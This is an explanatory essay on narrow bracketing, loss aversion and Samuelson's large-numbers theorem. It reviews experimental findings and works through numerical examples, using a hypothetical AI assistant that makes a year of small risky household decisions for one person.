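# Narrow Bracketing and AI Assistants: Judging a Person's Risks One at a Time or Together

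## Background: gambles, loss aversion and an assistant that decides many things

People often refuse a favourable bet offered alone but accept the same bet when it is bundled with others like it. Economists and psychologists attribute this to narrow bracketing, the habit of judging each decision by itself and ignoring other decisions whose outcomes will add to it. The habit matters in a new way once software decides for people, because a program that handles many of one person's choices can work out their combined outcome.

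Suppose Ruth leaves her household's small decisions to an AI assistant. Over a year it has to choose whether to buy the extended warranty on a washing machine, whether to pay more for a refundable train fare, how high an excess to accept on the home insurance (the part of a claim that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything), and how much of her spare savings to put into shares. There are dozens of such choices, most of them over sums she could lose without changing how she lives. In nearly all of them the safer option costs a little more on average than the riskier one, or earns a little less. Ruth would take the choices one at a time and usually pay for safety. Should the assistant do the same, or should it treat the year's choices as one large gamble and pick whatever gives the best total, which would mean turning down most of the warranties she would have bought?

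Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that algorithms are well suited to this kind of work because they can process every credit card and mortgage offer and monitor all of a person's bills without tiring. They also explain that the work is hard because people make mistakes and differ in what they want. If Ruth's fondness for warranties is a mistake, an assistant that copies it wastes her money, but if it is a preference, an assistant that overrides it no longer acts for her. Ludwig and colleagues propose that the assistant aim for the choice she would make if she had carefully processed all the information available at the time, and they treat the difference between that choice and her actual one as an error. A default that pushes everybody the same way rests on the assumption that everybody errs in the same direction, and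 a system that recommends whatever similar people chose rests on the assumption that errors average out to zero. Neither helps much with Ruth until we know why she pays for safety, and the theory of choice under risk offers two quite different explanations.

### Expected value and the falling value of money

The expected value of a gamble is its average outcome, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a fair coin flip wins Ruth $200 on heads and loses her $100 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = +$50. If Ruth is risk neutral, she chooses by expected value alone, so she accepts the gamble. She would be just as willing to accept a coin flip that won her $1,000,100 or lost her $1,000,000, because its expected value is also +$50. This makes it doubtful that anyone with ordinary savings is risk neutral about everything.

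Most people are risk averse at least some of the time, meaning they accept a lower expected value in return for less spread in the possible outcomes. The classic explanation is expected utility theory, in which a rational person assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for her, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Extra money usually adds less utility the more she already has. She spends her first thousand dollars on food and rent, and her hundredth thousand on something she would hardly miss. She therefore turns down a 50-50 bet to win or lose the same amount, which has an expected value of zero, because the dollars she could lose matter more to her than the dollars she could win.

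For large sums this explains a good deal, including why Ruth insures her house, but for a $100 loss it explains almost nothing. Suppose her utility is the natural logarithm of her total wealth, a common textbook choice under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same to her. If she has $20,000, accepting the coin flip raises her expected utility, because the average of ln(20,200) and ln(19,900) is slightly more than ln(20,000). She would accept it at any wealth W above $200, the point where (W + 200)(W − 100) = W².

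A more sharply curved utility function can explain why Ruth refuses the coin, but it also makes her refuse other bets. Suppose that her utility is exponential, of the form −e^(−aW), so that her attitude to a bet of a fixed size is the same however rich she is. For her to be just indifferent to the coin, a has to be about 0.0048 per dollar. With that value she also refuses every fair coin that could cost her $145, even if heads pays a billion dollars. Other utility functions have the same problem. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, cite formal demonstrations by Hansson in 1988 and by the economist Matthew Rabin in 2000 that, if people avoided small losses only because of the falling value of money, they would have to be implausibly averse to risk in general.

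### Loss aversion

People who are nowhere near their last $200 do refuse such coin bets, and the usual explanation is loss aversion, which means they give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people actually choose rather than how they should. In prospect theory, a person values changes from a reference point, often what she has now, rather than her total wealth. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ (lambda), is how many times more a loss weighs than a gain of the same size. In the simplest version, a gain of x dollars has the value x and a loss of x dollars has the value −λx. In the full theory, each extra dollar gained or lost can also matter less as the amount grows, and people can misweigh probabilities.

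Say that Ruth has a λ of 2.5 and otherwise values money in a straight line. The coin is then worth

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25

to her, and since refusing is worth 0, she refuses a bet with an expected value of +$50. She would accept it if tails cost her anything less than $80, because 200 ÷ 80 = 2.5. That ratio is also how many experimenters estimate λ in the first place. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, offered 360 recent car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland a series of coin flips, all of which won €6 on one side and lost between €2 and €7 on the other, and divided 6 by the smallest loss that each person refused. On the same reckoning the dividing line for Ruth's coin lies at a λ of exactly 2. Anyone above it refuses and anyone below it accepts.

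Ruth's choice can depend on her reference point. Suppose that she can raise the excess on her insurance from $250 to $750 and save $100 a year in premiums, and that she has a one in ten chance of making a claim. On average the change gains her 100 − 0.1 × 500 = $50, the same as the coin. If she measures from her present policy, she sees a 90% chance of being $100 better off and a 10% chance of being $400 worse off, which comes to 90 − 2.5 × 40 = −10, so she keeps the low excess. If she instead counts both premiums and claims as money going out, every outcome is a loss, her loss aversion no longer affects the comparison, and she prefers the high excess because it costs less on average. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, point out that λ cancels out of any gamble with only losses, so researchers need gambles that mix gains and losses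 to measure it. Ruth's policy and finances are the same in both calculations, so an assistant that knew her λ but not her reference point could still get her choice wrong.

A population can also show the caution that comes from the falling value of money without showing loss aversion. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans real-money choices. Only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, although the gamble is worth $7.50 on average, so most were cautious over gains. Yet 60% accepted a coin flip that won $10 or lost $12, which loses a dollar on average. A single scale from timid to bold cannot easily describe both results, and the second, about losses, is the relevant one for a coin like Ruth's.

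### How large λ is, and whether it is real

In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. They estimated a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This suggests that a loss weighs about twice as much as an equal gain.

An average λ of 1.955 falls almost on the dividing line between accepting and refusing the coin. A person with that λ and straight-line values finds the coin worth about +$2 and narrowly accepts it. If her values flatten out at the rate Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 (gains and losses raised to the power 0.88), the dividing line drops to about 1.84 and she narrowly refuses it. So the average person in these experiments does not clearly turn down this bet. Ruth, at 2.5, is more loss averse than the average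 estimate, though well within the range that researchers report.

The distribution behind the average is also lopsided. In the working paper, the raw estimates that Brown and colleagues collected have a mean of 1.97 and a median of 1.69, and about 94% of them are above 1, the value at which losses and gains weigh the same. Studies that report the mean λ across their participants average 2.95, against 1.83 for studies that report the median, which suggests that a few very loss-averse people pull the means up. The best-known estimate, 2.25, is the median that Tversky and Kahneman found in 1992 among 25 graduate students, who had no money at stake. Brown and colleagues think it is a bit too high. Unpublished papers gave values about 0.27 lower than published ones, which may mean that journals favour strong results, but the gap was not statistically significant. An earlier and much narrower meta-analysis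 by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, based on the original data from 17 articles, gave an estimate of 1.31.

Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general rule. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, observed that refusing a bet also leaves things as they are, so a preference for the status quo would explain the refusal without any special weight on losses. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that it does not support the claim that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, thought this conclusion was overstated but agreed that loss aversion is less robust and less universal than their field had assumed.

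The fullest reply came from *Moderating Loss Aversion*, in which Mrkva and colleagues measured loss aversion in five samples totaling 17,720 people, including more than 3,000 millionaires. Some of the studies used small stakes to address the objection that people are loss averse only when the stakes are large. People who knew more about a field or had more experience in it were less loss averse, but people at every level of knowledge and experience showed some loss aversion.

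Zeif and Yechiam then found a flaw in the design of such studies. In one of the tasks from Mrkva and colleagues, participants could win $100 and could lose $10, $25, $50 or $100. Three of the four losses are smaller than the gain, so a person who answered at random would appear loss averse, with an average λ of 3.47. When Zeif and Yechiam spread the losses evenly above and below the gain and shuffled the order, loss aversion disappeared for small amounts in five studies with 2,001 participants. It was slight at losses of around $40, with a mean λ of 1.16, and clear at $100, with a mean of 1.54.

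This is probably the most useful result for judging Ruth's coin because the stakes are close to hers, although the participants were paid a flat fee and the bets were hypothetical. With a λ of 1.54, the coin is worth +$23 to her and she would accept it. Together with the meta-analysis, the result suggests that a λ between 1.5 and 2 is a fair guess for a stranger facing a $100 loss, and that refusals like Ruth's are fairly common but not typical. Gal's objection is harder to quantify, and it bears directly on an assistant. If Ruth refuses the coin only because refusing takes no action, her refusals are weak evidence of how she weighs a lost $100, and she might well lose her reluctance once somebody else acts for her.

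Even a good average would be a poor guide to any one person. Across three representative samples of Americans, Chapman and colleagues found that 57%, 47% and 55% were loss tolerant, meaning they had a λ below 1 and gave gains more weight than losses. Among students, on whom psychologists and economists have most often tested loss aversion, the figures were 32%, 22% and 16%. When 87 economists were asked how many of the public would accept a coin toss that won $10 or lost $12, their average answer was 30%, half the true figure. Loss-tolerant people kept more of their assets in shares, but they also had fewer financial assets in total, had more often suffered a recent financial shock, and were more likely to gamble. An assistant that assumed a λ of 2 for everybody would be too cautious for about half of Americans by their own standards. An assistant that copied loss-tolerant people's attitude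 to losses would keep gambling for them.

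## Narrow bracketing: what it is and how experiments detect it

Ruth turned down the coin because she valued it on its own, and at a λ of 2.5 it was worth −25 to her. But she also faces other risks, such as her pay, her boiler and the value of her savings. Suppose they give her an even chance of ending the year $5,000 up or $5,000 down. If she counts the coin with them, she ends the year at +$5,200, +$4,900, −$4,800 or −$5,100, each with a probability of one in four. With the same λ, the coin now adds 87.5 to the value of her year, so she accepts it. The $200 win and the $100 loss both count at face value in a good year and two and a half times in a bad year, so the win outweighs the loss either way. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) make the general point that nobody can avoid all other risks, so a person who considers everything together will show hardly any loss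 aversion over moderate stakes.

A bracket is the set of decisions whose outcomes a person considers together when she chooses. The term comes from *Choice Bracketing* by Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999). They define broad bracketing as assessing the consequences of all one's choices together, and narrow bracketing as making each choice in isolation. They reviewed research on many kinds of decision and concluded that broad bracketing generally leads to better outcomes by the person's own standards, because it accounts for all the consequences, and that people often don't bracket broadly when they could. They also argued that narrower brackets give better decisions in some situations.

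*Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) gives an exact definition for risky choices. A person faces several sets of options at once, and every option is a lottery over changes in her wealth. If she brackets narrowly, she uses her preferences to choose from each set separately. If she brackets broadly, she works out the distribution of the total change in wealth for every combination of choices and uses the same preferences to choose among those distributions.

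This makes bracketing hard to detect. An observer sees only the choices, which depend on both the preferences and the bracket. Ruth's refusal of one coin flip fits a narrow bracketer with a λ of 2.5, but it also fits a broad bracketer who dislikes gambling for some other reason. To show that someone brackets narrowly, an experimenter needs a pattern of choices that no sensible preferences over the totals could produce.

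### The 1981 problem

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, found such a pattern. They gave people two decisions and asked them to look at both before answering. One was between

- A: a sure gain of $240, and
- B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.

The other was between

- C: a sure loss of $750, and
- D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

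Only 16% chose B and only 13% chose C. The most popular combination by far was A with D, which 73% picked.

Prospect theory predicts these choices if people take the decisions separately. Using the exponent of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated, and assuming people weigh probabilities accurately, the sure $240 has a value of about 124 and the gamble B about 109, so people choose A. The sure loss C has a value of about −339λ and the gamble D about −327λ, so they choose D. λ, the measure of loss aversion, cancels out in any choice between losses, so a person with no loss aversion would choose the same way. Both choices result from people's sensitivity to money fading as the amounts grow, which makes them cautious about gains and risk-seeking about losses.

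The totals look different. Treating the draws for B and D as independent, the four possible combinations are:

| Combination | Distribution of the total | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | −$510 for certain | −$510 |
| A and D | 25%: +$240; 75%: −$760 | −$510 |
| B and C | 25%: +$250; 75%: −$750 | −$500 |
| B and D | 6.25%: +$1,000; 37.5%: $0; 56.25%: −$1,000 | −$500 |

B with C has the same odds as A with D, but each of its two outcomes is $10 better. Economists say that B with C dominates A with D (in full, first-order stochastic dominance), meaning that for any amount of money, it gives at least as good a chance of ending up with that amount or more. B with C can still turn out worse, because if B wins nothing and D loses nothing, a person who chose A and D ends up $990 ahead. But before the draws, nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose A with D. When Tversky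 and Kahneman offered the two combined lotteries as a single choice, everybody chose B with C.

### Real money and a wider public

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the problem in London with 190 people, mostly students, dividing the dollar amounts by 100 and changing them into pounds. A day before each session, they emailed the participants to say that they would get £22 for coming and might gain or lose money on top of it. The email was meant to make people think of the £22 as already theirs, so that a £7.50 loss would feel like losing their own money. In the sessions with real payment, 28% chose A with D, well below the 60% that Tversky and Kahneman had found for small real stakes. But when Rabin and Weizsäcker added up the payoffs for another group and offered the four totals directly, nobody chose the one equal to A with D. Real payment made little difference, since 34% chose A with D when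 the same small amounts were hypothetical. With hypothetical amounts a hundred times larger, 54% did.

This problem reveals narrow bracketing only in people who are risk-averse about the gain and risk-seeking about the loss, so the 28% figure does not measure the share of narrow bracketers. Another 40% of the paid group took both gambles, which a risk-seeking person would do whether she brackets narrowly or broadly. The gap between 60% and 28% may therefore come from different risk preferences in the two groups, even if both bracketed equally narrowly.

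To get round this, Rabin and Weizsäcker put the original problem and three new ones to a representative sample of Americans, with hypothetical stakes, and estimated preferences and bracketing together. In the original problem, 66% chose A with D, against 6% when the screen showed the totals. Their best estimate was that people bracketed about 89% of decisions narrowly, but this relies on the strong assumption that everybody in the country has the same attitude to risk. One of the new problems also gave an odd result. About half the respondents made the worse choice when the decisions were separate, but 29% still made it when they could see the totals. Narrow bracketing cannot explain that 29%, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they have no good explanation for it.

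### Whose preferences lead to the mistake

Tversky and Kahneman chose their numbers to exploit people's tendency to be cautious about gains and bold about losses. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that people can make the same mistake without that tendency. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the lottery. The risk premium is the lottery's expected value minus that amount, which is what she would give up to avoid the risk. If adding the same sum to all of a lottery's outcomes changes her risk premium, an experimenter can build a pair of choices in which she loses money by deciding each one separately.

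The 1981 problem has the right form because B is D with $1,000 added to each outcome. For a narrow bracketer with the exponent of 0.88, the certainty equivalent of B is about $207, so she would give up $43 of expected value to avoid that risk. Her certainty equivalent for D is about −$721, which is $29 better than its expected value of −$750, so she would pay to keep that risk. If she is offered B or a sure $208, she takes the $208. If she is offered D or a sure loss of $722, she takes D. Together, these choices give her a 25% chance of +$208 and a 75% chance of −$792. The opposite choices would have given her a 25% chance of +$278 and a 75% chance of −$722, which is $70 better whether the gamble wins or loses. In general, she can lose any amount up to the difference between her risk premiums for the two gambles, here about $72 ($43 minus −$29).

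Narrow bracketers are safe from this only if their risk premium stays the same when every outcome of a lottery rises or falls by the same amount. For people who maximise expected utility, that means constant absolute risk aversion, the exponential utility function under which Ruth refused every coin flip that could cost her $145, however large the prize. Risk neutrality is the special case in which the premium is always zero. Few economists think either describes real people well, so nearly every narrow bracketer is exposed to some pair of choices like this. Rabin and Weizsäcker showed that even a slight tendency to weigh each gamble alone is enough to expose someone who mostly brackets broadly. If the gambles can depend on each other, only risk-neutral people are safe.

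The theorem shows that such pairs exist, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they do not address how common these pairs are outside the laboratory. But a person who faces many varied decisions makes a dominated choice overall if just one pair among them has this form, and Ruth's assistant faces dozens of decisions a year.

The same reasoning shows when bracketing does not matter. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) formally describes the preferences for which narrow and broad bracketing always lead to identical choices. Depending on how rich a set of options the person faces, these preferences range from expected utility through constant absolute risk aversion to utility that is linear in money. If Ruth were fully risk-neutral, she would lose nothing by taking her decisions one at a time.

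### Reading the bracket from the choices

A dominated choice proves that a person did not bracket broadly, but instead of bracketing narrowly she might have done something in between or chosen carelessly. Ellis and Freeman designed experiments that could refute each account separately, and ran them on paper with students at two Canadian laboratories.

In their risk experiment, 99 people divided tokens between assets that paid on a low roll of a die (1 to 3) and assets that paid on a high roll (4 to 6). One decision had two parts. In the first, a person had 10 tokens, each worth $1 on a low roll or $1.20 on a high roll, depending on the asset she chose. In the second, she had 16 tokens, each worth $1 on whichever roll she chose. If she split both lots evenly, she would get $13 on a low roll and $14 on a high one. If she instead put all 10 tokens from the first lot on the high roll, where they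 earn more, and 14 of the other 16 on the low roll, she would get $14 either way. No attitude to risk justifies the even split. A broad bracketer never leaves tokens on the low roll in the first lot while leaving some on the high roll in the second.

Only 13 of the 99 people came within one token of meeting that condition. People passed the test for narrow bracketing if they divided the 10 tokens the same way when that part appeared as a separate decision, and 76 of the 99 did so to within one token.

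Ellis and Freeman ran a parallel experiment in which people shared money between two strangers, and a third in which people bought imaginary apples and oranges from different budgets and earned cash according to a known formula. The formula rewarded a large and balanced basket, so the experimenters knew exactly which purchases would earn each participant the most. This let them estimate how much weight each person put on the basket from a single budget rather than the combined basket from all of them. The best fit put all the weight on the single basket for 64% of participants and all of it on the combined basket for 24%. Nobody's estimated weight was between about 0.25 and 0.72.

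Checking every choice a person made is a much more demanding test. In the published version of their study, *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2024), Ellis and Freeman reported that 40–43% of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing, depending on the experiment. A large group fitted neither, and some of them could be partial narrow bracketers, who consider both the part and the whole. But a model with an adjustable weight will fit many people whether or not it is true. In the risk experiment, there were about 63 million possible ways to answer, of which strict narrow bracketing allowed 6, strict broad bracketing 12 and the partial model 35,797. Ellis and Freeman therefore penalised each model for the share of possible behaviour it permitted. With this correction, they classified 74% of participants as narrow bracketers, 13% as broad and 6% as intermediate.

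The share of broad bracketers varied by task. In the 2020 version, it was 3% for risk, 10% for sharing and 28% for shopping. Ellis and Freeman suspect that people more readily consider their choices together when a task feels like a problem with a right answer than when it feels like a matter of taste. If so, people are especially likely to bracket narrowly when they choose between gambles, which are most of what Ruth's assistant has to decide.

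### Hedges that people price as gambles

Another way to detect narrow bracketing is to give someone a risk and then offer to sell her a lottery that cancels it. *Too risky to hedge* (Zheng and Zhou, 2025) did this with 176 people in Toulouse, who each made 228 choices about buying lotteries, with one choice paid for real. One lottery, for example, paid €10 half the time. In the investment task, a person decided how much of her €10 participation fee to spend on it. In one insurance task, she also stood to lose €10, and the lottery paid out exactly when she lost, so buying it removed the risk completely. In another, she stood to win €10, and the lottery paid out exactly when she failed to win.

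Expected utility theory implies that a cautious person pays less than €5 for this lottery as a gamble and more than €5 for it as insurance. A fully narrow bracketer ignores the risk she already holds and pays the same in all three tasks. Participants fell between these two predictions. They usually paid more for a lottery when it was insurance, so they noticed that it had some extra use. But the average price they paid for insurance was only €4.81 when the risk was over a gain and €3.95 when it was over a loss, for lotteries worth €5 on average.

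The differences between participants are more informative. People who had been cautious in the investment task paid about €1.30 less than the others for insurance over gains and €1.50 less for insurance over losses. A cautious person should pay more if she sees that insurance reduces her risk. People who bid low for everything would produce the same pattern, but Zheng and Zhou also sorted participants by how willing they said they were to take risks in general, a measure that didn't involve bidding, and the cautious again paid less.

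Zheng and Zhou fitted prospect theory to each person's choices and estimated that 28.4% bracketed fully broadly, 29.6% fully narrowly and 42% in between. Ellis and Freeman found only 6% in between. Method partly explains the difference. Zheng and Zhou estimated a weight for each person without penalizing the model for its flexibility, so some ordinary inconsistency probably shows up as partial bracketing. But they also argue that a study which sorts everybody into two types will count people in the middle as fully narrow, a criticism that applies to Rabin and Weizsäcker's estimate of 89%. The studies agree more closely on fully broad bracketers, who make up between a tenth and three tenths of the people tested. The middle group matters for an assistant because people in it see that their risks interact and may welcome help combining them fully.

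### Three things that look like narrow bracketing

Mental accounting is the idea most closely related to narrow bracketing. In the economist Richard Thaler's version, people sort money into categories such as food, rent and holidays, and bracket broadly within a category but narrowly across them. For example, a person might refuse to use holiday savings for a car repair. Mental accounting cannot explain what Ellis and Freeman observed, because they put the same good in both parts of a decision. A person who kept one account for apples and one for oranges would still have added together the apples from both parts.

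Correlation neglect is a mistake about how outcomes move together, such as treating shares in two airlines as unrelated. Ellis and Freeman distinguish it from narrow bracketing on the grounds that someone who neglects correlation knows which combinations she can have but misjudges how risky they are, while a narrow bracketer judges each option correctly but overlooks the combinations. Rabin and Weizsäcker's version of the 1981 problem rules out correlation neglect, because they told participants that all the draws were independent. Correlation neglect is harder to rule out in the hedging experiment, because a hedge works only through correlation. Zheng and Zhou tried to do so by stating that the purchase guaranteed a fixed result, showing outcomes that occurred together in the same colour, and letting participants continue only if they could work out their final earnings. A participant who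 passed this test could still lose sight of the link when bidding.

People's choices in these experiments repeatedly went wrong in the same direction, whereas arithmetic errors would have scattered them in all directions. In the risk experiment, 44% of participants came within one token of passing every simple test for narrow bracketing, while random choices would do so 0.4% of the time. The shoppers also had a table of what each basket would earn, so they had no formula to work out. Other errors do occur, since 29% of people got the survey question wrong even with the totals in front of them. Those errors would have inflated the count of narrow bracketers if Rabin and Weizsäcker had not run the version with the totals shown.

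### Why people do it, and whether an assistant would

Read and colleagues conjectured that narrow bracketing comes from limited mental capacity, because combining risks is harder than assessing them one at a time. That must be true for a whole year of decisions, since even thirty yes-or-no choices have more than a billion combinations. It is a weaker explanation for two choices on one sheet of paper, and the evidence for it in that case is thin. Rabin and Weizsäcker found no significant effect of education on the rate of dominated choices, and in Toulouse, people who scored well on tests of reasoning and numeracy bracketed only slightly more broadly than others. Zheng and Zhou report that a 2019 study by Koch and Nafziger found more consistent support for the idea that people bracket narrowly to control themselves.

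The way choices arrive probably matters more. Offers come one at a time, each with a price and a deadline, and nothing about a warranty reminds a person of her home insurance. The London students who saw the totals never chose the worse combination, but some students of the same ability who saw the parts did. In a 2015 study that Zheng and Zhou describe, Guiso asked people about a hypothetical coin flip that won €180 or lost €100, nearly the same bet as Ruth's. People whom he had first led to think about the risks to their earnings were significantly less likely to turn it down. Habit presumably accounts for the rest, since somebody who has always judged offers one at a time may never learn what this costs her. Ellis and Freeman list this kind of unawareness among the possible causes, and saw some weak signs of learning among the shoppers but none in the other two experiments.

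Limited capacity hardly justifies narrow bracketing by an assistant, because software can estimate the distribution of a year's total without listing every combination. But the other causes of narrow bracketing can easily affect an assistant too. If Ruth asks about the washing machine in March and the train fare in June, and the assistant keeps no record of March, it brackets narrowly however well it calculates. It also cannot account for a risk that she never mentions, such as a job that may not last the year. And if its developers train it to predict what people like Ruth would choose, it will learn from choices that most of them made one at a time.

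## What happens to risk when many gambles are added together

An assistant that does keep a record of March can work out what Ruth's decisions come to over the year, and her coin flip shows how much that changes. One play, which wins $200 or loses $100, is worth −25 to her at a λ of 2.5. Two plays counted together leave her $400 up with a probability of one in four, $100 up with a probability of one in two, and $200 down with a probability of one in four. The pair is worth

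0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = +25

to her, so she accepts two plays although she refuses one. When the tosses differ, she sees a single gain of $100, and the lost $100 never gets its extra weight.

Over 100 plays the average total is 100 × 50 = $5,000. Each play ends $150 above or below its average of $50, so its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is $150. If the plays are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to 100 × 150² = 2,250,000, and the square root of that is $1,500. A total of zero is therefore 3.33 standard deviations below the average, and under a normal curve the chance of a total that low or lower is about 0.04%. The exact probability is close to this. With k wins her total is 300k − 10,000 dollars, so she loses money only if she wins 33 times or fewer, and the chance of that is about one in 2,300.

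| Plays | Average total | Standard deviation | Worst case | Chance of a net loss | Worth to Ruth (λ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$50 | $150 | −$100 | 50% | −25 |
| 2 | +$100 | $212 | −$200 | 25% | +25 |
| 10 | +$500 | $474 | −$1,000 | 17% | +444 |
| 25 | +$1,250 | $750 | −$2,500 | 5.4% | +1,228 |
| 100 | +$5,000 | $1,500 | −$10,000 | 0.04% | +5,000 |

Over a hundred plays, her loss aversion hardly matters. A net loss is very unlikely and would average only about $350, so she would turn the bundle down only if her λ were above 30,000.

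### Samuelson's colleague and the theorem

The coin bet comes from a story the economist Paul Samuelson told in 1963 in *Risk and Uncertainty*. He offered the bet to some colleagues at lunch. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept if Samuelson let him make 100 such bets. Prices have risen about tenfold since then, as Whelan (2024) notes in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, so the equivalent bet today would win $2,000 or lose $1,000. The colleague also said no to playing just twice. If, like Ruth, he valued gains and losses each in proportion to their size, his λ was above 3 and his three answers were consistent.

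But he had also told Samuelson that he believed in maximising expected utility, and Samuelson thought this was inconsistent with his answers. Samuelson proved that if a person who maximises expected utility would refuse a bet at every level of wealth she might reach while playing, she must refuse any number of independent plays of it.

The proof is easiest to follow from the last bet backwards. Suppose that she starts with wealth W and has played 99 times. She now has somewhere between W − 9,900 and W + 19,800 dollars. By assumption she would refuse a single play at every one of those levels, so whatever happened earlier, a hundredth play would lower her expected utility. She therefore prefers 99 plays to 100. That makes the ninety-ninth play the last one, and the same reasoning shows that she prefers 98 plays to 99, and so on down to no plays over one. If S₁₀₀ is her total result after 100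 plays and U is her utility function, then

E[U(W + S₁₀₀)] < E[U(W + S₉₉)] < … < E[U(W + S₁)] < U(W)

where E means the probability-weighted average. Each step relies on independence, because she has to face the same coin whatever the earlier tosses did.

Samuelson's sketch began with the first bet, and the philosopher Lara Buchak objected that a person who knows more bets are coming might have a reason to accept the first one. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, avoided this by starting from the last bet, and showed that the argument needs less than all of expected utility theory. It needs transitivity (a person who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C) and a dominance principle (a person who would prefer to stop after every possible result of 99 plays prefers 99 plays to 100). Whether a rational person has to accept the dominance principle is disputed. Other theories of choice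 don't assume it, and Chew and Epstein (1988), in *The Law of Large Numbers and the Attractiveness of Compound Gambles*, showed that under some of them a person can refuse one bet at any starting wealth and still accept many.

### How much the theorem loses when its condition fails

The condition is that Ruth refuses the single bet at every wealth level she could reach. An exponential utility function with a = 0.005, a little above the value that makes her indifferent to the coin, meets this condition. One play is then as bad as a sure loss of $1.65. Because her attitude to the coin doesn't change with her wealth, 100 plays are exactly 100 times as bad, the same as a sure loss of $165. It is hard to believe that anybody would pay that much to avoid a bundle that gains $5,000 on average and loses money one time in 2,300.

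Samuelson warned in a footnote against stretching the theorem, writing that a long sequence might well be optimal if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher wealth and losses at lower wealth are not infinitely bad. Ross (1999) went further in *Adding Risks*, concluding that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Hammarlid (2002) reports in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* that Ross found that only risk-neutral and exponential utility functions reject the same gambles at all wealth levels.

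The theorem doesn't apply to Ruth, for example, if she measures everything from the wealth she had before the first toss. Her loss aversion then amounts to a utility function with a kink at that point, and she refuses the coin only near the kink. After a win she is up $200, which is worth 200 to her, and a second toss takes her to +$400 or +$100, which is worth 250 on average. After a loss she is down $100, which is worth −250, and a second toss takes her to +$100 or −$200, which is worth −200 on average. She accepts the second toss either way. If she instead takes a new reference point after every toss, each coin is worth −25 again and she refuses all hundred.

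In Hammarlid's general case, the chance of ending with a net loss falls exponentially as the number of plays grows, but large losses become possible and may be very painful. A long enough sequence becomes acceptable if the pain of a loss grows slowly enough with its size. For this coin, the pain must grow more slowly than an exponential with a rate of about 0.0048 per dollar, the same number that made Ruth indifferent. Straight-line loss aversion meets this condition, however large λ is. Hellwig (1995), in *The assessment of large compounds of independent gambles*, went further and gave conditions under which a person prefers whichever large bundle has the higher expected value. This holds if her absolute risk aversion, which measures how much she dislikes a small risk of fixed size, approaches zero both as her wealth becomes very large and as her debts do.

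Whelan objects to those debts. He made the standard assumption that people become less averse to a fixed risk as they get richer, and he ruled out bundles that could take a person's wealth below zero. Using a utility function more curved than the logarithm (−1/W, where W is wealth), he calculated that a person needs $401 to accept one play of the coin, $435 to accept two and $1,103 to accept eleven. The threshold rises with the number of plays, so anyone who refuses one also refuses two. Whelan proved this for bets small enough for a standard approximation to hold, and found the same pattern numerically for larger ones.

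A person with $10,001 could lose all 100 tosses and still have $1. To refuse the bundle, they would need a risk-aversion coefficient of at least 8.5, which is implausibly high (logarithmic utility has a coefficient of 1). To refuse a single toss, they would need an absurdly high coefficient of at least 48. Anybody between those values would take one toss and refuse a hundred, the opposite of what Samuelson's colleague chose. Whelan concludes that the colleague's odd choice was refusing the single bet, probably because of loss aversion. Whelan's result seems more useful for judging the choices of somebody who cannot borrow without limit, while Ross's seems to better show how little the theorem proves about people in general.

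An assistant can also adjust as results come in, which Samuelson's colleague could not do. Samuelson held him to all 100 tosses and told him only the final result. Whelan cites a 1996 result by the economist Christian Gollier that the freedom to stop makes people accept sequences they would otherwise refuse. Someone with $395 and a utility of −1/W refuses one toss and also refuses to commit to two. But she accepts if she may stop after the first, planning to play again only if she wins. Ruth's decisions arrive over a year, so her assistant can become more cautious if the early ones go badly.

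### What does not shrink

Suppose a fair coin toss wins $200 or loses $100. By the law of large numbers, the average result per toss tends to get closer to $50 as the number of tosses grows, and its standard deviation falls from $150 for one toss to $15 over 100. The standard deviation of the total rises from $150 to $1,500, because it grows with the square root of the number of independent tosses. The chance of a net loss falls only because the average total grows faster, in proportion to the number of tosses. The worst case also grows in proportion, from −$100 to −$10,000, although the chance of losing all 100 tosses is one in 2¹⁰⁰.

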